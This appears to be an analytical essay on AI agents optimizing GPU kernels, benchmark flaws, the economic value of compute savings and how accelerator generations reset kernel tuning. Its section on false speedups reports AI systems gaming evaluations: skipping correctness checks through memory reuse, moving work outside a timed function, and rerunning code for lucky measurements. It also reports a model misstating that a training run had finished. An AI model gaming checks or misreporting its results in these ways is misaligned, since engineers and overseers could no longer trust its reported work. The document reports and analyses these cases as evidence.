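Scores rose when language models could see error messages and timing data from their earlier attempts, from 12% to 43% on single operations, from 36% to 72% on sequences, and from 12% to 18% on complete models. Repeating a task without feedback also helped on some tasks. On the sequences, DeepSeek-V3 went from 4% with one attempt to 37% with a hundred. But it never produced a correct kernel for any of a group of 34 convolutions (an operation common in image models) in a hundred attempts at each.

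METR, a research organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, suspected that models could do better with a larger budget. Ouyang and colleagues had spent less than a dollar per task. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that spent up to $35. It ran eight attempts at once, and whenever one finished, it started another from an existing version, chosen based on speed. Most models made 300 attempts at each task. METR also removed 45 flawed tasks and added 14 harder ones based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3.

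METR measured the speedup on each task by dividing the running time of the original PyTorch code by that of the best attempt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together achieved an average speedup of 1.81×, compared with 1.05× in the original KernelBench results. Adding the newer o3-mini raised the average to 2.01×. METR attributes most of the improvement over the original results to the agent software and better prompts, so a low benchmark score can result as much from a small budget as from a weak model.

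The 2.01× average speedup is relative to PyTorch code that nobody had optimized, which is easier to beat. The average also cannot fall below 1, since METR kept the original code whenever every attempt was slower. The tasks covered only inference on a single H100. These speedups are still valuable for a small research group. METR calculated that using o3-mini to optimize a program pays for itself if the program will run for more than about 27 hours on an H100.

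The same speedups would have been of little use to a large laboratory. METR's agents never produced anything as sophisticated as FlashAttention 2, an attention kernel written by experts, and failed when METR asked them to adapt it to new constraints. METR estimates that leading laboratories spend around five engineer-years on optimizing inference for each model design, about 100,000 times the resources its agents used. Employees of such laboratories agreed with METR that the agents' kernels did not come close to improving on the laboratories' own. These results date from February 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

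### Speedups that were not real

An AI system rewarded for measured speed will sometimes exploit flaws in the evaluation. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves GPU kernels much as AlphaEvolve evolves programs. Sakana reported that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Outside programmers soon tested them and found that some of the most impressive ones did not work as reported. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited the way the evaluator handled memory, which let some kernels skip the correctness check.

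METR found what was probably a similar case when it reviewed its own results by hand. The reference code's correct answer was still in the GPU's memory when the new code allocated space for its output. PyTorch apparently reused that memory for the new output, so the new code could pass the check without calculating anything.

Other false speedups come from flaws in the tasks. One KernelBench problem required the mean of a softmax, a function whose outputs always sum to 1. The mean therefore depends only on the input's size, and a program can return it without reading the input's values. In other tasks, all the correct outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01. Because the checker accepted errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed. METR removed both kinds of task. It also discarded 17 solutions that used several CUDA streams, which are separate queues of work on a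 GPU, because it could not time them reliably.

Later researchers tightened the tests. *The FM Agent* (2025) reduced the permitted error from 0.01 to 0.0001 and increased the number of timed runs from 10 to 128. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* made the tasks much larger, because some had been too short to time well. One simple operation that took 0.013 milliseconds now takes about 7. An independent project with a similar name, Manifund's *KernelBench*, publishes full transcripts of the agent's work and accepts a result only after auditing it for cheating. Its organizer has disqualified several apparently impressive results after these audits.

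Newer models still find loopholes. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a task to speed up training code. The timer measured only one function call, so the model moved all the relevant computation into another function that wasn't timed. Anthropic excluded attempts that cheated in this way and had people check the best attempts.

Mythos Preview also exploited random variation. After finishing one optimization task, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted that the typical time was about 7.58. The 1.4% difference hardly matters on a benchmark where code becomes 50 times faster, but it is larger than the 1% that Google saved on Gemini's training. False gains of this size could easily mislead engineers who are improving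 well-tuned code.

### Stronger baselines

An AI-written kernel is useful in practice only if it is faster than what engineers can get without it. Anyone can run torch.compile, so *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) uses that compiler's speed as the minimum an AI-written kernel should beat. By July 2026, the models in that study rarely beat torch.compile on operations limited by arithmetic, such as large matrix multiplications. They did better where fusing operations could reduce memory traffic, and there they could beat uncompiled PyTorch (eager mode).

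This pattern limits how much a whole training run speeds up. If matrix multiplications take 70% of the time and get no faster, doubling the speed of everything else makes the run only 1 / (0.70 + 0.15) = 1.18 times as fast. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because engineers at large laboratories have already fused many of the other steps.

Two newer benchmarks come closer to the work of a professional kernel engineer. Turing's *Introducing KernelQuest* (2026) presents 100 tasks written by engineers, in which an agent can measure which parts of a program are slow, revise its kernel and measure again. *D2K-Bench* (2026) starts from designs by human experts and tests whether agents can turn them into efficient kernels, so it measures implementation skill separately from design skill.

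### Speedups of 50 and 400 times

The largest published speedups come from Anthropic, which gives each new model the same optimization tasks. In one, the model receives code that trains a small language model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. In another, it has to speed up a kernel. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI's contribution to its own development. The other figures are from the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

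| Model | Training code | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | about 3× | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 252× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34× | 190× |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 51.9× | 399× |

The training figures are averages, while the kernel figures are each model's best result. That may be why Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor on the kernel. With an experimental agent setup, Opus 4.6 reached 427×, more than Mythos Preview reached with the standard setup.

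A 52-fold speedup is not possible on production code. Meta trained Llama 3 405B at 41% utilization, so running the same arithmetic 52 times as fast on the same chips would require over 2,100% utilization. If 80% is the practical ceiling, code that becomes 52 times as fast must have started at around 1.5% or below, unless the model also removed unnecessary arithmetic or switched to a faster number format. Anthropic itself warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and does not represent a speedup of real training.

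Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 1 hour to make the kernel in the kernel task 4 times as fast, 8 hours to make it 200 times as fast and 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. The easy gains run out quickly, since the last 32 hours add only a factor of 1.5. Laboratories have presumably long since done the equivalent of the first 8 hours of work on every kernel that matters to them.

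Comparisons between models, and between models and people, are more informative. On the training code, Mythos Preview's average result was 1.5 times as fast as Opus 4.6's. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup, and Mythos Preview's code was about 13 times as fast as that. This is strong evidence that AI can quickly optimize code that nobody has worked on before. Research labs write a lot of such code for experiments, and experts never look at much of it. Making this code faster could speed up research even if the main training runs hardly benefit.

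### Distributed training and debugging

There is much less evidence about work on many chips at once. KernelBench and METR's study used single GPUs, and the Manifund project has only announced its tasks for groups of eight connected H100s. In *MLSYSIM*, automated search only matched Meta's own layout. None of the results above includes the utilization of a large training run before and after an AI agent reconfigured it.

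Interruptions took up 23% of the calendar time in Reflection AI's Beam run, so avoiding all of them would have given the run 1 / 0.77 = 1.3 times as much working time. Better debugging software could recover some of that time by helping engineers find the causes of failures sooner, though it cannot prevent every hardware failure.

Anthropic describes one such case, where a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little other information. Claude examined the running jobs, tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the same work would normally take two to three days. The jobs might not have been down for all of that time, because engineers can often undo an upgrade while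 they look for the fault.

More systematic evidence comes from Anthropic's internal use of its coding agent. On the most open-ended tasks, which included the crash above, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure covers all kinds of software work, and another Claude model judged whether each session succeeded.

Anthropic also studied 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while investigating a problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, acting as judge and knowing how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. This comparison favors the AI because Anthropic picked moments when the person chose badly. In 127 other cases, where the person had chosen well,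 the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic evidently believes that its models can help with large-scale training. The system card for its later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, describes safeguards that make the models less effective when users ask for help developing frontier language models. It lists distributed training infrastructure as an example.

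Mythos Preview's mistakes suggest that engineers still had to check its work closely in early 2026. An Anthropic employee asked it to write a tutorial on adapting GPU optimizations to another type of accelerator. The tutorial included a nonexistent function and a diagram with the stages of a training pipeline in the wrong order, and the employee kept finding errors after asking for a fact-check. In the same session, the model reported that a training run had finished and processed all of its text. It had mistaken the run's target for its actual progress, and caught the error only when the employee questioned the claim.

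## How reported savings compare with the yearly growth of compute

Without the 1% cut in Gemini's training time, Google would have reached the same amount of compute slightly later by adding chips. The length of that wait is a useful measure of what a saving is worth. If compute grows G-fold a year, it grows by a factor of G^t in t years. Setting G^t equal to m, the factor by which a saving multiplies compute, gives

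days of growth = 365 × ln(m) / ln(G)

A 1% cut in training time lets the same chips do 1 / 0.99 = 1.0101 times as much work. If compute grows fivefold a year, that gain equals 365 × ln(1.0101) / ln(5) = 2.3 days of growth. Doubling utilization equals 157 days of growth, or about five months.

The result differs from the time saved on a particular run. A 90-day run that becomes 1% shorter ends about 22 hours earlier. If the laboratory still trains for the full 90 days, it gets a model trained with 1% more compute. It could also have got that extra compute by starting 2.3 days later with more chips.

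### Current growth rates

Of the kinds of growth researchers measure, growth in the compute used to train frontier language models, the largest of their time, most closely matches what a faster training kernel improves. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that this compute has grown 5× a year since 2020. The rate is uncertain. In an earlier analysis of language models that ranked among the ten largest at their release, up to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth since mid-2020 at 5.0× a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.1× to 7.3×. A 1% cut is worth 3.2 days of growth at the lower rate and 1.8 days at the higher one.

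The supply of chips grows more slowly. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. The world's total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which also estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while if the company takes a larger share of the chips.

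Savings in inference need to be compared with a different measure of growth, because memory speed often matters more for inference than peak arithmetic speed. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×.

Algorithmic efficiency is growing too. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so they could compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks. They estimated how much capability extra compute adds by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in one family share a training method. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.72) added 0.168 units of capability. Frontier models improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute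 explained. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute, so efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

That estimate depends heavily on the choice of model family. The first two Llama generations give 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The full range runs from 1× to 50×. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found much slower progress in small experiments, which combined published training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and used at most 10^19 operations per model. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, they come to 44× in six years, or 1.9× a year. But these experiments left out reinforcement learning, unpublished methods and any gains that appear only in large runs.

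The table shows how many days of compute growth would match each of four savings, at different growth rates. Speedups of 1.6× and 4× are roughly the smallest and largest gains that better utilization could still bring to today's training runs. The slowest rate, 1.49× a year, is how fast chip performance per dollar has grown since 2023. Purchases of computing power would grow at about that rate if spending on chips stayed flat.

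| What grows | Growth per year | 1% cut in time | 1.6× speedup | 2× speedup | 4× speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 9.2 | 430 | 634 | 1,269 |
| Computing power sold per quarter | 2.5× | 4.0 | 187 | 276 | 552 |
| World stock of AI compute | 3× | 3.3 | 156 | 230 | 461 |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4× | 2.6 | 124 | 183 | 365 |
| Frontier training compute | 5× | 2.3 | 107 | 157 | 314 |
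| Frontier training compute × algorithmic efficiency | 30× | 1.1 | 50 | 74 | 149 |

The last row is the right comparison for effective compute, because algorithms also improve while a laboratory waits for chips. By that measure, Google's 1% saving equals about one day of growth.

### If training compute grows more slowly

When compute grows more slowly, each saving equals more days of compute growth, because a laboratory would have to wait longer for the same improvement. Training compute may already be growing less than fivefold a year, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025 because the leading laboratories usually keep their compute secret.

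Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

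These totals are far below the trend. Epoch AI estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. At fivefold yearly growth, the largest models would have reached 1.25 × 10^27 two years later, over 12 times the level that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. The largest Claude models may be closer to the trend. Vladimir Nesov noted in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so a few could have used more.

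If outsiders overestimated every year's models by the same factor, their growth rate would still be right. It would be too high only if their errors grew over time. In an extreme case, frontier training compute would have only doubled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026, from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations. That is growth of 1.26× a year, and a 1% cut would equal 16 days of growth.

A saving's value in effective compute would change much less. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. At 0.168 units per factor of e in compute, effective compute grew by e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26× a year. The 0.168 comes from Llama models, so it does not depend on guesses about closed ones. If closed models used less compute than outsiders thought, better algorithms must account for more of their improvement, and the total stays near 26×. Kaplan also thinks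 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. At 26× a year, a 1% cut is worth 1.1 days of growth. The individual Llama families give totals from about 16× to 100× a year, at which the same cut is worth 1.3 to 0.8 days.

Even this may overstate the value of a saving in 2026. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. A change in loss does not translate directly into a multiple of compute, but the faster fall suggests that growth rates estimated in 2025 are out of date.

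Growth in physical compute may slow over the next few years, however. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which expects them to reach about nine months around 2027. Longer runs are probably not worthwhile. If runs stopped lengthening and developers did not compensate with more chips, compute growth would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year, and a 1% cut would be equal to 2.9 days of growth.

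Money is the other constraint on the growth of compute. Yearly investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

### How many savings a year would matter

A single saving raises effective compute once, however many days of compute growth it equals. To raise the growth rate, a laboratory has to keep finding new savings. Matching fivefold yearly growth with 1% cuts alone would take ln(5) / 0.01005 = 160 cuts a year, or about three a week. Sixteen cuts a year would add a tenth to the logarithmic growth rate, raising yearly growth from 5× to 5.9×. If compute grew only 2.5× a year, the corresponding numbers of cuts would be 91 and 9. Each cut would have to remove 1% of the time left after the others, so two fixes for the same idle time would not count as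 two cuts.

Published results from AI systems fall far short of 16 such savings a year. Google has announced only one. AlphaEvolve also recovered 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centers, but that would count as most of another saving only if it applied to accelerators. The real number is probably higher, because laboratories have little reason to publish every saving.

One large saving can replace many small ones. Reflection AI shortened each step of its Beam run by 10% by replacing a single kernel, which equals about ten 1% cuts. ByteDance's systems work on its 175-billion-parameter model equaled about 16 such cuts, so a laboratory that made an equally large saving every year would meet the lower target. But human engineers found these savings, and ByteDance had much less room for a second overhaul after reaching 65% utilization.

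Frequent savings should also show up in the utilization of whole training runs, even if laboratories keep individual savings secret. Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute since 2018 by source. The number of chips grew about 1.7× a year, the length of runs 1.5× and the speed of each chip 1.4×. Utilization grew 1.1× a year among the 22 models for which it is known, accounting for about 7% of the growth. That is equivalent to nine or ten 1% savings a year from the work of the whole industry. The 90% interval for utilization growth runs from 1.0× to 1.2×, so there may have been no improvement, and utilization in the largest documented runs has since fallen. To add a tenth to growth, AI would have to supply 16 such savings a year on top of what people would have achieved.

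AI could not sustain this rate indefinitely on the same chips and models. The remaining room for improvement, a factor of 1.6 to 4, equals 47 to 138 cuts. At 16 cuts a year, that room would run out in three to nine years.

### Whether the comparison is fair

AlphaEvolve's 1% saving came from one early project, while the growth of compute reflects the investment of a whole industry. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0, which is now far behind the best models, and newer systems may well find larger savings. The maximum possible gain is therefore better evidence than Google's first result. If automated engineers recovered all the remaining capacity tomorrow, the gain would be large for any laboratory, but training compute growing fivefold a year would match it in 107 to 314 days.

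A more serious difficulty is that some of the growth credited to chips comes from the systems engineers who keep them busy, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out. Epoch AI's figures give a rough upper bound on the engineers' share. Suppose chips became 1.4× faster each year, but training would have gained nothing from this without new software. Engineers would then deserve credit for the growth in both chip speed and utilization, which together make up about 32% of the total. That is equivalent to about 44 separate 1% cuts every year. The true share must be lower, because old code usually runs somewhat faster on new chips. People did nearly all of this work, so AI would speed up growth only by what it adds to their work.

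Software savings are also far cheaper than chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so saving 1% would be worth almost $100 million a quarter. The same percentage saving in training alone would be worth less, although research and development took most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of the year, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Days of automated experiments surely cost much less than this, so a laboratory should make every such saving it can find. But it can't keep buying more savings as it buys chips, because each has a limit. However much Google spent on improving its kernel, it could not have saved more than about 5% of Gemini's training time that way.

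A software saving takes effect on all suitable chips at once, while a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Suppose a laboratory whose compute grows fourfold a year orders chips equal to 1% of its current stock. If they arrive in two years, the stock will be 16 times as large, and the new chips will add only 0.06% to it. By then, a 1% software saving would have helped for two years and would still add 1%. The days in the table already include this advantage, because the formula treats a saving as a lasting increase in all of a laboratory's compute from the first day. If the saving comes from a kernel that engineers must replace for the next generation of chips, the table overstates its value.

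## How each new accelerator generation reopens headroom

A faster kernel saves time only while a laboratory uses the chip it was written for. For example, kernels built on the matrix instructions of Nvidia's H100 do not run on its successor, the B200. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that engineers had to rewrite them from scratch. Until they finished, the new chips ran more generic code that left much of their extra speed unused. Automated engineers could finish the rewriting sooner, but this leads to sustained growth only if the benefit gets larger with each generation.

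### Why old kernels waste new chips

An Nvidia GPU contains more than a hundred processors, each with tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach et al., 2026) reports that one tensor core instruction covers 64 rows of a matrix on the H100 and 128 on the B200. The H100 stores the results in registers, a small memory that the program also needs for other calculations. Each B200 processor has 256 kilobytes of separate tensor memory for the results, which leaves room for larger tiles, the blocks into which a program divides a matrix. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, raises the limit on shared memory, the fast memory beside the arithmetic units, from 228 to 328 kilobytes, so the best tile sizes may change again.

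New accelerators also change which operations can run at the same time. On the A100, a program that starts a matrix multiplication has to wait for the result. On the newer H100, it can do other work in the meantime, while a separate unit fetches the next data. Code written for the A100 runs on the H100 but still waits for each result. Similarly, a Rubin GPU can count the data arriving from another GPU, so the two exchange fewer messages to confirm a transfer, but only if engineers adapt their communication code.

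Even chips of the same generation can need different kernels. *MpFA* points out that attention kernels written for Nvidia's consumer Blackwell chips cannot fully use data center Blackwell chips such as the B200, which have tensor memory.

Finally, the parts of a chip do not speed up equally. The table compares peak BF16 speed with memory bandwidth and with how fast the chip's special-function units can calculate exponentials, which language models use in large numbers.

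| Chip | Began shipping | Peak BF16 (teraFLOP/s) | Memory (terabytes per second) | Peak operations per byte | Peak matrix operations per exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 312 | 2.04 | 153 | 128 |
| H100 | October 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 256 |
| B200 | late 2024 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 | 512 |
| B300 | second half of 2025 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 | 256 |
| Rubin | mid-2026 | 4,000 | 19.2 to 22 | 182 to 208 | 128 to 256 |

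Rubin's memory bandwidth is given as a range because NVIDIA's specification lists 19.2 terabytes per second, while an NVIDIA technical post lists up to 22. The last column assumes that a Rubin processor performs as many BF16 operations per clock cycle as a B200 processor, which matches the official peak if the chip runs at about 2.2 gigahertz. The lower figure in that column is for 16-bit exponentials, which Rubin calculates twice as fast as 32-bit ones.

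Between the A100 and the H100, peak speed tripled while memory bandwidth grew only 1.6×, so kernels had to do nearly twice as much work on each byte to reach peak speed. That ratio has since stopped worsening, and it improved on Rubin. The ratio of matrix speed to exponential speed worsened for longer. From the A100 to the B200, each processor's matrix speed quadrupled, but it still calculated only 16 exponentials per cycle. Nvidia doubled that number in the B300, and Rubin returns to the A100's ratio when exponentials are calculated in 16 bits. In BF16, at least, these imbalances have not grown steadily, but most of Rubin's added speed is in formats with fewer bits.

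### FlashAttention from the A100 to the B200

The limited speed at which the chip computes exponentials matters most in attention. An attention kernel multiplies two matrices to get a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax then takes the exponential of each score and scales the results so that every row sums to 1, and the kernel multiplies them by a third matrix. FlashAttention, a series of kernels by Tri Dao and colleagues, does this one tile at a time, so the full table of scores never has to pass through the chip's main memory.

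At a common model size, each score takes 512 matrix operations and one exponential. By the ratios in the table, an H100 needs twice as long for the matrix operations as for the exponential. A kernel that finished one before starting the other could therefore keep the tensor cores busy at most 67% of the time. The limit would be 80% on an A100 and 50% on a B200. Doubling the speed of the tensor cores alone thus lowers their utilization.

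FlashAttention-2 came out in July 2023 and reached only 35% of peak on the H100, where good matrix multiplication kernels reach 80 to 90%. It used the A100's instructions and largely worked through its steps in sequence. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among groups of threads. One group only fetches data, and two others take turns, so that one calculates exponentials while the tensor cores multiply matrices for the other. In one typical case, taking turns raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 teraFLOP/s. With all its changes, FlashAttention-3 reached up to 740 teraFLOP/s, or 75% of peak.

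On the B200, a tile of 128 by 128 scores takes 1,024 cycles of matrix multiplication and 1,024 cycles of exponentials, so under this schedule any delay in the exponentials leaves the tensor cores idle. FlashAttention-4 therefore calculates 10 to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times that of the hardware exponential, but rounding the result to BF16 adds a much larger error in both cases, so the difference almost disappears.

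A second change reduces rescaling. To keep the exponentials from overflowing, the kernel subtracts the largest score so far from each score, and normally rescales its earlier results whenever a larger score appears. FlashAttention-4 skips the rescaling unless the correction would exceed a factor of 256, and accounts for the difference at the end.

The backward pass has a different bottleneck, shared memory traffic, which on the B200 would take 3,328 cycles per tile, compared with 2,560 for matrix multiplication. FlashAttention-4 pairs thread blocks so that each loads only half of a matrix they both need, which cuts the traffic to 2,688 cycles. Zadouri and colleagues report that the forward pass reaches up to 1,613 teraFLOP/s, or 71% of peak.

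*GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) simulated FlashAttention-3 on a B200, a Blackwell GPU, with its instructions replaced by Blackwell equivalents. The translated kernel was still slower than FlashAttention-4. Translation alone was not enough because the B200 favors larger tiles and looser coupling between a kernel's stages.

Some of these improvements soon became obsolete. *FLAMIA* (2026) describes attention kernels for the B200 and B300 that use the polynomial. The B300 computes exponentials faster, which made the polynomial counterproductive in one 8-bit version, so the developers switched it off there.

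By September 2026, there was little left to gain on the B200 in some cases. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that subtracts a fixed number in the softmax instead of the largest score, which removes the need for rescaling. The kernel reached 1,787 teraFLOP/s, or 79% of peak. In one profile, the tensor cores were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all the remaining idle time would add only 3.7%. The rest of the gap to the official peak probably comes from the chip running below its official clock speed under heavy load.

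However, the record applies only to attention in which every token can attend to every other. For causal attention, the kind most language models use, the new forward kernel was 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4. Accuracy was also lower, with an error of up to 1.5% in one gradient instead of 0.2%.

| Kernel | Published | Chip | Months after shipping began | Best share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
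| FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | H100 | 9 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | H100 | 21 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | March 2026 | B200 | about 15 | 71% |
| Stashuk and colleagues | September 2026 | B200 | about 21 | 79% |

Public kernels therefore took one to two years to approach the practical ceiling. The dates probably overstate the delay. The first *FlashAttention-4* code came out eight months earlier, according to a blog post that doesn't give the code's speed, and large laboratories may have had good private kernels sooner.

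A model can roughly represent this pace with a time constant, the time it takes the gap below the ceiling to shrink to 37% of its original size. This assumes that the ceiling is 80% of peak and that the gap shrinks by the same proportion every month. On the H100, going from 35% to 75% in 21 months implies a time constant of about 10 months. For the B200, the same post reports that FlashAttention-4 is 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as code from Triton, a general-purpose kernel compiler, which suggests that Triton code reaches roughly 26 to 34% of peak. With 30% as the starting point, a rise to 71% in 15 months implies a time constant of about 9 months.

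### A model of the reset

Rounded figures for the H100 are enough to estimate what faster tuning would be worth. Let utilization start each generation at 35% and approach 75%. After t years, it is

u(t) = 0.75 − 0.40 × e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the time constant. The average over a generation of L years is

0.75 − 0.40 × (τ/L) × (1 − e^(−L/τ))

If a generation lasts two years and the time constant is one year when people do the work, average utilization is 58%. If AI cuts the time constant to 0.1 years, or about five weeks, the average rises to 73%, and the laboratory gets about 1.27 times as much computation from the same chips. At fivefold yearly growth in training compute, that gain equals 53 days of growth.

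The benefit is greatest while the chips are new. About ten weeks into the generation, the automated laboratory runs 1.65 times as fast as the other one. By the end of the two years, it runs only 1.08 times as fast, and the process starts again with the next generation. The next table shows average speed over four generations, assuming that each doubles peak throughput.

| Generation | Peak throughput | Average speed, people only | Average speed, with AI | Gain |
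|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 1.27× |
| 2 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.46 | 1.27× |
| 3 | 4 | 2.31 | 2.92 | 1.27× |
| 4 | 8 | 4.62 | 5.84 | 1.27× |

The absolute difference between the laboratories doubles with every generation, but their ratio stays the same. In this comparison, automation gives a level gain, even though it has to recover the lost capacity in each generation just to keep the original 27%.

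The 27% estimate is probably too high. With a human time constant of 0.8 years, which is closer to the FlashAttention record, the gain is 1.21×. The model also assumes all the chips arrive on the first day. If they arrive steadily over the two years, most start work after people have already improved the software, and the gain falls from 1.27× to 1.19×. These figures are for attention kernels alone, and a training run spends much of its time on other work, some of which needs less rewriting.

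### Whether AI shortens the ramp

The best evidence on new hardware comes from Nvidia's *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), in which a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 improved an attention kernel for the B200 over seven days without human help. Unlike AlphaEvolve, the AVO agent decides when to read documentation, measure a kernel, fix an error or return to an earlier version. A supervising mechanism steps in when the agent stops making progress.

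The agent explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. Its best kernel reached 1,668 teraFLOP/s, or 74% of peak. On causal attention, it was 5.0 to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 but only 0.4 to 3.5% faster than the kernel in Nvidia's cuDNN library. On non-causal attention, the gains for shorter sequences were within measurement noise.

The agent's kernel checked at every step whether it had to rescale its earlier results, and skipped the multiplication if it did not. This check forced groups of threads to wait for each other, so the agent removed it and always multiplied, using a factor of 1 when no rescaling was necessary. The change made the kernel 8.1% faster on non-causal attention and 1.6% faster on causal attention. Later, the agent moved a few registers from a group of threads that had some to spare to one that had run out, which added another 2.1% in the non-causal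 case.

These results do not show that an agent could have shortened the ramp from the beginning. The agent had FlashAttention-4's source code as reference material, and it worked more than a year after the B200 began shipping, when people had already done most of the tuning. A later kernel by Stashuk and colleagues was also about 7% faster than the agent's best, although the tests may have differed in power limits and other settings.

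The agent did better where experts had presumably put in less effort. Within seven days, it made a kernel for Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to ordinary attention that needs less compute, up to 4.1 times as fast as a widely used version. In 24 hours, it sped up an 8-bit kernel for mixtures of experts by 1.6×. It took about 30 minutes to adapt its attention kernel to models in which several sets of queries share keys and values, and the result beat cuDNN by up to 7.0%. Human engineers often leave such variants for later, so automation may shorten their ramps more than the main kernel's.

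Better tools also help. FlashAttention-4 uses a Python-based language in which its forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for FlashAttention-3's. This saves far more time for an agent that tests hundreds of versions than for a person who tests a few a day.

### Other chip families

Most laboratories cannot use all AI chips interchangeably. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend chips each have their own programming tools, and a kernel written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language, does not run on any of them. Meta has the same problem with its own MTIA chips, which it uses alongside GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

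*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes Meta's attempt to automate the porting. The system searches through versions of a kernel much as AlphaEvolve does, and looks up hardware details in a knowledge base. The knowledge base lets it write kernels for MTIA, even though language models have not seen code for such private chips in training. Meta tested the system on 160 standard PyTorch operations on three hardware platforms, and all 480 kernels gave correct answers. In production, it cut development time from weeks to hours, and some of its kernels ran up to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions.

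Automating kernel development saves a large amount of labor. Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and optimize a kernel for one platform. At that rate, 160 operations would take one engineer between 6 and 25 years for each new chip. Meta also reports that new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes existing optimizations obsolete.

A missing kernel can do more harm than a slow one. If MTIA lacks a kernel for an operation that a model needs to prepare its data, Meta has to run that step on separate CPU servers. In one case, this raised the response time of the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds. Meta's advertising models have to answer within 100 milliseconds, so such a delay can make a chip unusable.

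However, KernelEvolve optimizes recommendation models, and Meta's main examples involve running them rather than training them. Porting the training of a large language model is harder because communication between chips matters more. Ibarra and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell-generation links have several times the delay of the links on TPUs and Trainium. A schedule designed to hide long delays on Nvidia GPUs may therefore be a poor choice on other chips.

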